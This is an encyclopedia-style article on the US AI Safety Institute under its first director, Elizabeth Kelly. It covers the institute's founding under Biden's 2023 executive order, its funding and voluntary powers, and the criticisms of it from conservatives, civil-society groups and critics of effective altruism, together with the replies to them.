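# Criticisms of the US AI Safety Institute under Elizabeth Kelly, and the replies to them

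## What the US AI Safety Institute was and what powers it had

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a small office of the American government that tested advanced artificial intelligence models, wrote guidance for the companies that build them and did research on AI safety. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. President Joe Biden's administration announced the institute in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly was its first director, from February 2024 to February 2025. The office still exists under another name.

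Conservatives called the institute a route to regulation. Civil-society groups and some scientists thought it gave too much weight to speculative catastrophes, and others objected that its agreements with AI companies were voluntary and not binding. Most of these critics were objecting to the institute, the Commerce Department or the executive order on AI that Biden had signed two days before the institute was announced, and few criticized Kelly personally. Much of the dispute is about what the institute could require anyone to do.

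### Origin in the 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. The order covered competition, workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI, as well as safety and security, which are the subject of Section 4 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). In that section, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines. These included a generative AI companion to NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary handbook on managing the risks of AI. They also included guidance on evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and procedures for red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system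 for flaws.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the US embassy in London, TIME reported, during her visit for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The announcement was deliberately timed to coincide with the summit. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, dates it to 1 November. Britain announced its own AI safety institute a day later.

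The Department of Commerce (2023) said the new institute would support the duties that Biden had just given the department. It was to give researchers places to test AI systems, and to help write standards for checking how safe and secure models are and for showing whether a person or an AI made a piece of content. Akin Gump also listed work against algorithmic discrimination and on AI that preserves privacy. The announced remit was broader than the institute's later focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

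### Elizabeth Kelly

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly director on 7 February 2024. Kelly came from the White House, where she was Special Assistant to the President for Economic Policy at the National Economic Council and worked on financial regulation and technology. According to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), she earlier served in the Obama White House and on Biden's transition team, and helped build a financial technology start-up that Capital One's investing arm bought. Her degrees are in law, social policy and the liberal arts.

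Press coverage of Kelly often uses the phrase "driving force", which comes from the Department of Commerce's announcement of her appointment, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In it, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, called her a driving force behind Biden's executive order on AI as a whole. The department's biography limits the claim to the order's "domestic components" and names competition, privacy, and support for workers and consumers. By either account, she had helped write the policy that the institute would carry out, and an administration official told TIME that she had worked on the order from the beginning.

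Others provided the technical expertise. Elham Tabassi, the NIST scientist who had led work on the Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became head of safety. In the same announcement, Kelly said the first priority would be the tasks in Biden's order, and that she hoped to build the institute into "a long-term asset for the country and the world".

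Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Kelly left the institute on 5 February, after a year leading it. Insurance Journal reported that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear at that point.

### Testing, guidance and research

Kelly divided the institute's work into testing, guidance and research when Gregory Allen interviewed her on 31 July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS published the transcript as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

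Testing meant building sets of evaluations and running them on new models before their developers released them. The main concern was that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. Kelly thought the government could offer something the companies lacked, because the institute could call on specialists from the defence and intelligence agencies, Homeland Security, and the health and energy departments. In July 2024 the tests were still being planned, and she expected the first ones within the year, based on commitments from the leading developers. The institute later signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before release.

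On guidance there was more to show. The previous Friday, exactly 270 days after Biden signed the order, NIST had issued final versions of three documents: the generative AI companion to its framework, guidance on secure software development and a plan for international work on standards. The institute published a draft of its own on the same day, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices for developers, and gave the public 45 days to comment. ("Dual-use" means that the same model can serve good or harmful ends.)

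Allen pressed Kelly on the institute's research, since American agencies do not usually combine research with testing and guidance. She answered that no one could write guidance once and leave it unchanged because too much was still unknown, including why models produce some of their outputs and which safeguards work.

She also limited the institute's work to the underlying frontier models, leaving particular uses of AI, such as decisions on loans or job applications, to the regulators who already had authority over them. The institute would choose models more by their capabilities than by their size, because smaller and cheaper models kept improving on scientific benchmarks in ways that surprised people.

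The institute had a consortium of outside organisations, with more than 200 members when NIST announced it on 8 February 2024 and about 280 by the time of Kelly's interview. Members included AI developers, health and financial companies, universities, civil-society groups, and state and local governments. VentureBeat reported a membership fee of $1,000 a year. Members contributed expertise on questions such as red-teaming, risk management and the watermarking of synthetic content, and some sat on task forces from the summer of 2024. The consortium had no authority over its members or anyone else. The frontier developers belonged to it, so companies whose models the institute hoped to test were also advising on how to test them.

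### Money

The institute began with no appropriation of its own. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that it was "an unfunded mandate via the executive order". Senators of both parties had asked for $10 million the month before, and they got it in March, though Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives the sum as "up to $10 million". Schumer called it a down payment. In the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), two Republicans and two Democrats welcomed the money together.

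Ten million dollars was under one per cent of NIST's budget, which VentureBeat put at just over $1.6 billion. According to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), NIST asked in March 2024 for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, though not all of that would necessarily have gone to the institute. In March 2025 Congress extended the 2024 funding arrangement to the end of September.

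The institute's budget is usually compared with that of its British counterpart, but figures for the British budget vary. In the CSIS interview, Allen put it at £50 million a year, or about $65 million. Chowdhury had spoken of $100 million paid out at $10 million a year, which would have made the two institutes' annual budgets equal. Later reporting is much closer to Allen's figure. An Associated Press story from November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the American office still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute receives. The British budget is probably six to eight times the American one.

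### What was voluntary and what was mandatory

The institute could not require a company to submit a model for testing, or block or delay a release because of test results. There was no penalty for ignoring its guidance. At CSIS, Kelly described the institute as "not a regulatory organization" and linked that status to the need to move quickly in a new field.

Voluntary guidance can still have an effect if customers press companies to follow it. In the interview, Allen imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading the institute's document and then asking Google or Microsoft to show that it follows the recommended practices. Kelly agreed and added that the federal government is also a potential buyer.

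Biden's order did contain one binding duty on AI developers, and it was a duty to report. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Secretary was to require companies developing powerful dual-use models to tell the government about:

- their training activities, and how they protect them from attack
- who owns and holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company secures them
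- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done about them

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Until the department set other criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Kelly told Allen that most models then on the market had used up to about 10^25, a tenth of the general threshold, so the rule was meant for the next generation.

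This duty belonged to a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because BIS had a legal power that NIST lacked. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from companies to assess the industrial base behind national defence. Presidents had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. BIS began by sending a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, twelve days before Kelly's appointment.

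In September 2024, BIS published a draft rule that would make the reports regular (Federal Register, 2024). A company would notify the bureau each quarter of any training run above the threshold, including runs it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS would keep the answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds for models and computing clusters. The draft includes no step for BIS to approve or refuse a model, so even the order's mandatory requirements, as BIS proposed to run them, would have given the government information but no veto.

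Allen said in the interview that he would have expected Kelly's institute to be in charge of this. She replied that BIS was responsible for the regulatory requirement under the Defense Production Act, and that the two offices worked closely together. When he asked whether companies would have to report safety problems, she left the question open, because BIS was leading the work and had not finished the rules. She also said the institute was interested in models below 10^26 operations. A smaller model with striking new abilities could fall outside the reporting duty, but the institute might still want to test it.

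The separation was not complete, though, because in two cases other agencies would have given legal force to text written by NIST. The red-team results that companies had to give the government were to be "based on guidance developed by NIST", so a voluntary document would have shaped a compulsory report. Under Section 4.3, Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure, and White House officials were then to coordinate steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

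### From US AISI to the present name

- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The institute outlived it.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 25 June 2026: The House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
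- July 2026: The director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.
- 29 September 2026: Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, by an order that Compton (2026) describes in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- 12 October 2026: The center had a new name by this date, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

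## The charge from the right that the institute was a route to regulation

The more careful conservative critics accepted that the institute had no power to regulate, but they worried about what others would do with its guidance.

### How voluntary guidance could become regulation

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, made this argument in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published on the day Biden signed the order. Thierer did not object to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a voluntary document, or to agencies consulting it. But he worried that Biden was encouraging agencies across the government to use the framework while Congress was passing no AI laws, and that they could "gradually convert" it into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". This could happen through small steps, a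 danger he called "death by a thousand cuts". He was particularly concerned about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue unfair and deceptive practices in almost any market, and about the government's ability to attach conditions to the technology it buys.

Thierer wrote this two days before Harris announced the institute, so he was criticizing the order. In March 2024 he repeated the objection to a House subcommittee, at a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", and again praised NIST for helping developers handle risks "in a flexible fashion". He wanted Congress to write a national policy itself.

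When senators proposed to write the institute into law, the R Street Institute's *Welcome to the Techlash* applied Thierer's warning to their bill too, arguing that in practice it would codify what Biden was already doing.

The best evidence for the back-door argument came a year after Thierer's article, from Dean Ball, an analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024), Ball conceded that Biden's order imposed almost nothing on companies beyond a modest reporting duty. He then followed the Risk Management Framework through the documents that other officials had written since NIST published it in 2023:

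- The White House budget office told agencies to draw on the framework "as appropriate" in their own use of AI.
- Legislators in Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut wrote bills on AI used for important decisions, such as those on loans and jobs. Companies using such systems would have to run a risk management programme, with NIST's framework as the explicit standard. Only Colorado's bill became law.
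- The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the FTC that OpenAI was, among other things, not complying with the framework, although nobody is obliged to comply with it.

Ball thought the framework's breadth made this worse. It covers possible harms to individuals, organisations, society and the planet, so a determined lawyer will always find something a company has left undone.

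Ball's examples are real, but they concern a document that NIST wrote before the institute existed, as required by a law Congress passed at the end of Trump's first term. The institute's own draft guidance on the misuse of AI models (NIST AI 800-1) was less than four months old when his essay appeared. He gave no example of a legislature or regulator adopting the draft.

### Cruz's charge of regulatory capture

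On 31 July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee met to vote on the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law. In his opening statement, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, accused AI companies of regulatory capture, which means bending public rules to serve the firms they are supposed to govern. The committee published the statement as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

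Cruz said that rich AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies talk up their inventions as uniquely dangerous, although the existential dangers are "all theoretical". The companies then, he said, "systematically place former employees inside the government" to write frameworks and bills on the responsible use of their products, and applaud when a new bureaucracy results. He thought this would protect large incumbents from competition and drive innovation to China.

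Cruz came closest to criticizing Kelly when he discussed the bill. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he said it would codify a "radical" institute "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". He named no one, but "White House political officials" fits Kelly, who had come from the National Economic Council and had helped write Biden's order. The phrase "members of big tech" fits the institute's leaders poorly. Kelly had worked in financial technology and Tabassi at NIST. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, but he left in 2021 and then founded a research nonprofit. Big technology companies advised the institute through its consortium but did not run it.

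Kelly joined Anthropic later in 2025, after leaving the government. Anthropic was one of the two developers that signed testing agreements with the institute while she was director. Cruz's complaint in 2024 was about people moving in the opposite direction, from companies into government.

The capture argument is also missing a step. A large company gains an advantage from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but rivals can ignore a voluntary guideline. The guidance would therefore protect nobody from competition unless it became compulsory, so Cruz needed Thierer's argument to be right as well.

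### Bias and misinformation as safety topics

Cruz also objected to what the government counted as a safety problem. In his statement he mocked the idea of a bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change" and wiping out humanity. At the same meeting he criticized NIST's guidance on generative AI, published in final form five days earlier, for listing misinformation, environmental effects and the amplification of historical biases among its risks. That November he explained his fear that rules about misinformation would lead to government control of speech.

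Ball made a narrower version of the objection. He pointed out that under NIST's framework, a developer who has reduced harmful bias may still have an unfair system, because the system could "exacerbate existing disparities". Ball read this as a progressive political programme presented as technical advice. Reasonable people disagree about whether engineers should be responsible for disparities they did not create.

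The documents that Cruz and Ball criticized on these grounds came from NIST's general work on AI, while Kelly's institute had a narrower agenda. On the day of Cruz's speech, she told CSIS that NIST AI 800-1 was about deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and synthetic content showing events that never happened. Cruz listed cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the AI risks that Congress could guard against now, and he was sponsoring a bill against AI-generated sexual images of real people. He disagreed with the institute's programme less than his speech suggests. Some civil-society groups wanted the institute to do more about bias.

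### The letter about foreign influence

In November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about a British research nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. He wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes the letter at length.

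Cruz alleged that the Centre was a foreign principal because its leaders worked from Britain, most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens, and its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office". He also alleged that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington and sent comments to federal agencies without registering. He linked the Centre to the institute because it belonged to the institute's consortium and "seems to have helped shape" NIST AI 800-1, which cites the Centre's work several times.

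Cruz asked for an investigation, which does not establish that anyone broke the law. The Centre does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Cruz's evidence that the Centre influenced the institute is thin, since about 280 organisations belonged to the consortium and a citation shows only that the drafters had read the Centre's research. Cruz also described NIST AI 800-1 as "expected to act as a regulatory framework" for companies designing AI models. The draft was voluntary, so this was again a prediction about how others would use it.

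### The replies from Kelly, the bill's sponsors and industry

Kelly answered the charge of regulation by saying that the institute was "not a regulatory organization". In August 2024, in the Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, she addressed the broader worry that safety work would slow the industry down: "Safety enables trust, enables adoption, enables innovation." She had earlier said at CSIS that something going wrong could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation, which gave companies their own reason to cooperate. Gregory Allen, the host there, compared AI to electric cars, saying that far fewer people would buy one if it had a 10 per cent chance of bursting into flames.

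This is plausible, but Kelly's own example does not quite support it. She cited aircraft safety, where other countries had adopted American requirements, and then acknowledged that her institute issued only guidance and best practices. If compulsory rules made people willing to fly, the example is a better argument for regulation than for an institute that issues voluntary guidance, which is roughly where her conservative critics suspected the argument would lead.

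The bill's lead sponsors were Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Both stressed that the standards would be voluntary. Cantwell said the institute would bring together experts from companies and government to promote the standards, and Young thought they would allow for innovation "while accounting for potential risks". Cruz was not speaking for his whole party, since two Republicans besides Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, also sponsored the bill.

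The committee approved the bill by voice vote. Cruz had offered several amendments to cut back Biden's order, without success, though the committee accepted at least one of his proposals. That proposal would have required the White House science office to tell agencies to keep out of their AI policies any guidance that one race or sex is inherently superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist.

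In October 2024 more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities asked Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year. The advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation and a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, led the effort. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called authorization the most important AI policy that lawmakers could pass that year in the group's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Jason Oxman, the head of the trade association, said other governments were moving ahead and a permanent institute would provide certainty.

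Cruz could have cited the letter as an example of companies applauding a new bureaucracy. But universities and safety groups with no market share to protect also signed it, and all the signatories asked for a body that writes voluntary standards.

The House Science Committee had by then approved its own bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

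### Does voluntary guidance harden into rules?

NIST's history with cybersecurity is probably the best test of Thierer's prediction. Liu (2026) reviewed that history for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*.

In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a Cybersecurity Framework, and NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. Congress passed a law that year confirming NIST's role and keeping the framework voluntary. In 2016 the officials in charge of annual security audits at federal agencies reorganized their measures around the framework's five main functions. They did this without a new law or order, and from then on every agency was in effect following the framework.

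In 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework and gave them 90 days to report on how they were doing so. An agency that did poorly risked losing part of its technology budget. Procurement rules then required government contractors to comply too. Later, Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states passed safe-harbour laws, which give an organisation a defence against lawsuits over a data breach if its security programme follows a recognised standard such as NIST's.

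So a voluntary NIST document became compulsory for part of the economy after three years. It remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole, the group NIST wrote it for. The safe-harbour laws reward companies that follow the framework and do not penalize those that ignore it. Thierer was right about the direction of change, but the result is far from the "regulatory cage" in his title.

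Other voluntary schemes have not led to regulation. In 2012 Obama published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles on personal data that he openly hoped to turn into law. His administration drafted a bill in 2015. Industry thought it would block innovation, consumer groups thought it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress would introduce it.

According to Liu, the difference arose because a president controls federal agencies' budgets and contracts but had no similar power over a company like Facebook. AI looks more like the cybersecurity case, because the government buys a lot of it and developers want the business. Liu, writing after Trump had set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models in June 2026, wants guidance to become law, while Thierer feared that it would. Both consider government purchasing a likely way for that to happen.

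Kelly had already agreed at CSIS that buyers such as banks and the government could use NIST AI 800-1 to question developers, and she hoped it would "arm the entire ecosystem" to hold them accountable. A bank that does this is not a regulator, and the developer can look for other customers, but the federal government is a harder customer to give up. Kelly also expected more countries to pass AI laws and thought some consensus on their content would be useful, so a voluntary American test could become part of a binding foreign rule.

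None of this had happened to NIST AI 800-1, which was still a draft when Kelly left in February 2025. Donald Trump, who had ordered agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework during his first term, was president again.

### What the Trump administration and Congress did next

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. If the institute had been mainly a route to regulation, this would have been the time to close it. Instead, some Republicans pressed to keep it, and in May 2025 the House select committee on China asked for it to be expanded.

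Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI, for reasons close to the critics'. He said in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not name any institute standard that had limited anyone.

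The new center kept most of the institute's duties. It would remain within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. Lutnick added work on foreign AI systems, including possible back doors in them, and told the center to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. His list did not include bias or the labelling of synthetic content. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

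Republicans then took up the codification that Cruz had opposed. Representative Jay Obernolte of California told a hearing in early 2026 that he would introduce a bill to make CAISI permanent. He said the office had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, and that it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the plan and wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards. Obernolte also called CAISI's model evaluations essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". Thierer had warned about very nearly the same process, which Obernolte was offering as a reason to keep the office.

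The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill that June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress had allowed for 2026, and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte thought even that sum was too small. Roll Call reported that he proposed an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

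He was also working on broader legislation, the Great American AI Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the bill would have CAISI brief Congress on companies' reports of catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. That would bring the office closer to a regulatory system than it had been under Biden, who gave the reporting duty to a different part of the Commerce Department.

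On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed binding regulation. Their FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks from frontier developers, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would meet Thierer's request that Congress decide such things openly, but auditors would still need standards, and CAISI's voluntary ones would be an obvious choice. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor.

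## The charge that the institute favoured speculative catastrophe and had ties to effective altruism

Obernolte, who spent much of 2026 trying to make the office permanent, had been one of its earliest critics. In December 2023 he and five colleagues on the House Science Committee questioned the quality of the AI safety research the new institute was about to fund. In March 2024 a group of civil-society organisations asked the Commerce Department not to neglect the harm AI was already doing. The same month, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign because the institute was about to hire Paul Christiano.

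These complaints need separate answers, because an institute could fund poor research on the right problems or hire an excellent scientist to work on the wrong ones. Critics often combine the complaints into one about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing catastrophe from AI, including human extinction.

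### The House Science Committee's letter and RAND

The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees signed the letter of 14 December 2023. Kelly's appointment was still eight weeks away, so they wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio.

In *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lawmakers called findings in AI safety "often self-referential" and thought they had not benefited enough from outside experts' criticism. People in the field also disagreed about its scope and definitions. The lawmakers warned that developing good tests for successive language models could take years, even before anyone looked at how different industries were using the models. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as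 other recipients of federal research money.

They also objected to how NIST was choosing those researchers. According to Lucas's spokesperson, NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that they intended to give grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on the institute or in a briefing for congressional staff.

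Politico identified one of the groups as RAND, a long-established think tank, in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. Its sources were two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. Senior RAND staff had contributed heavily to Biden's executive order. RAND had also received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes. The lawmakers named neither group, but in a footnote they cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

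NIST answered that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". It would not say whether its staff had told the committee about RAND. NIST's answer is consistent with the account from Lucas's office, since officials can plan an award before anyone has approved it. Politico's report does not show that RAND received the money.

The lawmakers' doubts about the research were also a reason to put the institute inside a measurement agency. Rumman Chowdhury welcomed the committee's letter as a sign that Congress was starting to realize how much measurement matters. Two months later, in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, she said she was glad the institute was part of NIST, which she called "sort of the adults in the room".

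### The civil-society letter

The civil-society groups cited the House letter in their own letter to Raimondo, *Ensuring "AI safety" into the future begins with how we address algorithmic harms now* (2024), which they copied to Kelly. Twenty-one organisations signed it on 18 March, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Some signatories belonged to the institute's consortium.

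The groups called the evidence for existential risks from AI "in many ways speculative" and contrasted those risks with harms already documented. Private Medicare plans had used algorithms to cut off care for older patients. A false facial-recognition match had led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. Language models had repeated discredited ideas about race in answers to medical questions.

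They accepted that novel risks "warrant some attention", acknowledged that Biden had told NIST to work on them, and welcomed its efforts to recruit specialists. But they worried about balance, particularly because NIST faced budget cuts and might have to choose among priorities.

They mainly argued that NIST could prepare for future risks by working on present ones. They said developers should test systems before deploying them, assess their effects on people, keep measuring those effects and repair any harm. The groups called these methods "evergreen" because an agency that learned to use them on algorithmic discrimination could also use them on a new threat, such as AI hijacking critical infrastructure.

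They also wanted sociotechnical evaluation, which tests an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. They wrote that finding technical vulnerabilities helps prevent cyberattacks, but that understanding how people behave around a computer system can matter just as much.

The argument works better for procedures than for tests. An office that has learned to collect and investigate reports of biased hiring software could do the same for AI-assisted cyberattacks. But an audit for racial bias will not show whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. Testing for that requires chemists and different methods, so with a budget of $10 million the institute had to choose, to some extent, between present and future harms.

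### Paul Christiano's appointment

VentureBeat published its report on Christiano in early March 2024, before the government had announced his appointment. It reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign because they feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. (Longtermism is the view that the long-term future of humanity deserves priority.) One source also alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process. The appointment reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

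The evidence for a staff revolt is limited. VentureBeat attributed the threats to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the threats could have come from a large group or only a couple of people. VentureBeat did not confirm any resignations. It had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had not heard back when it published.

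A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described the story as "a mutiny brewing" over Christiano, who it said had predicted a "50/50" chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Christiano did speak of a 50/50 chance of doom on a podcast in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2024) noted. But according to a social media post reproduced in The Daily Beast's article, he was talking about what could happen once AI systems reach human-level intelligence.

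VentureBeat also interviewed Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who defended Christiano with reservations. Biden's order had given NIST and the institute work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for it. On social media he said that quick hiring deserved praise because the order's deadlines required it. But he understood why NIST scientists were apprehensive, since they were used to methodical, well-grounded measurement, whereas the institute was trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". If the appointment drove out NIST's best scientists, he hoped Raimondo would reconsider.

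Raimondo went ahead in April, and the Commerce Department gave technical reasons for choosing Christiano in its announcement. He had a doctorate in computer science, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and started a project there to test frontier models independently of their developers. At OpenAI he had led the team working on language model alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. When Kelly defended her team at CSIS that July, she described Christiano, her head of safety, as one of the method's inventors.

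This is a strong record for someone whose job was to design and run tests of AI models. It does not make him the expert on chemical or biological weapons that Kaushik's praise might suggest, but Kelly was relying on other agencies for that expertise. It also does not answer the staff's reported worry about his judgement of which risks matter. The best answer to that worry is his job description, in which the department assigned him to test for "capabilities of national security concern". That task came from Biden's order and would have fallen to whoever held the post.

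The rest of the leadership team had more varied interests. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had trained as an anthropologist and managed research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who writes on ethics and technology, handled relations with civil society as a senior adviser. Mark Latonero, who led the international work, specialized in the social effects of technology. He had advised the United Nations human rights office and worked on NIST's Risk Management Framework. Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, came from another part of the Commerce Department. VentureBeat's sources had objected only to Christiano. Kelly remained in charge, and the critics who feared an effective altruist takeover offered no example of Christiano changing the institute's priorities.

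### Did the institute cover present harms?

In September 2024 TIME asked Kelly what AI safety meant to her. "We take a really broad view of AI safety", she said. She listed harms "in the here and now" to privacy and from synthetic content, along with risks to national security and public safety.

Her answer did not mention bias or discrimination, two of the civil-society groups' main concerns. She had already said that existing regulators should handle AI in lending and hiring. Her view therefore covered more than extinction, but less than the groups had asked for.

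The institute's draft guidance on misuse had the same gap. It explicitly excluded bias and discrimination, as Serena Oduro (2024) pointed out in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*. Oduro works at Data & Society, one of the organisations that led the March letter. The guidance did cover sexual images of children and sexual images made without the subject's consent, both present harms. Oduro thought covering them made the omission harder to defend, because such abuse is itself rooted in violence against women.

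NIST's wider work on AI did cover bias. Its generative AI companion to the Risk Management Framework listed "harmful bias and homogenization" among twelve risks and recommended monitoring how systems affect different groups. Oduro welcomed this but complained that the final version was less specific than the draft about how to do the monitoring. Cruz had objected to the same document for including bias at all.

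Oduro traced the institute's narrower focus to before Kelly arrived. In November 2023 NIST held a workshop to plan the consortium, and one proposed working group was called "Society and Technology". Oduro asked for civil-society concerns to be part of every group's work as well. Instead, she recalled in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), the "Society and Technology" group became one on "Safety & Security".

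Kelly's institute listened to its critics. On 13 September 2024 its leaders and staff attended a session at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, moderated it with Christine Custis. The participants included Data & Society, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance, RAND and several universities. The organisers published a summary, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

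The participants still found the institute's mission unclear. They accepted that security risks could have far-reaching consequences, but wanted the institute to work on the effects of current AI too. Some mentioned failures in systems that control water supplies, and bias in language models, which they thought could become more dangerous if nobody dealt with it.

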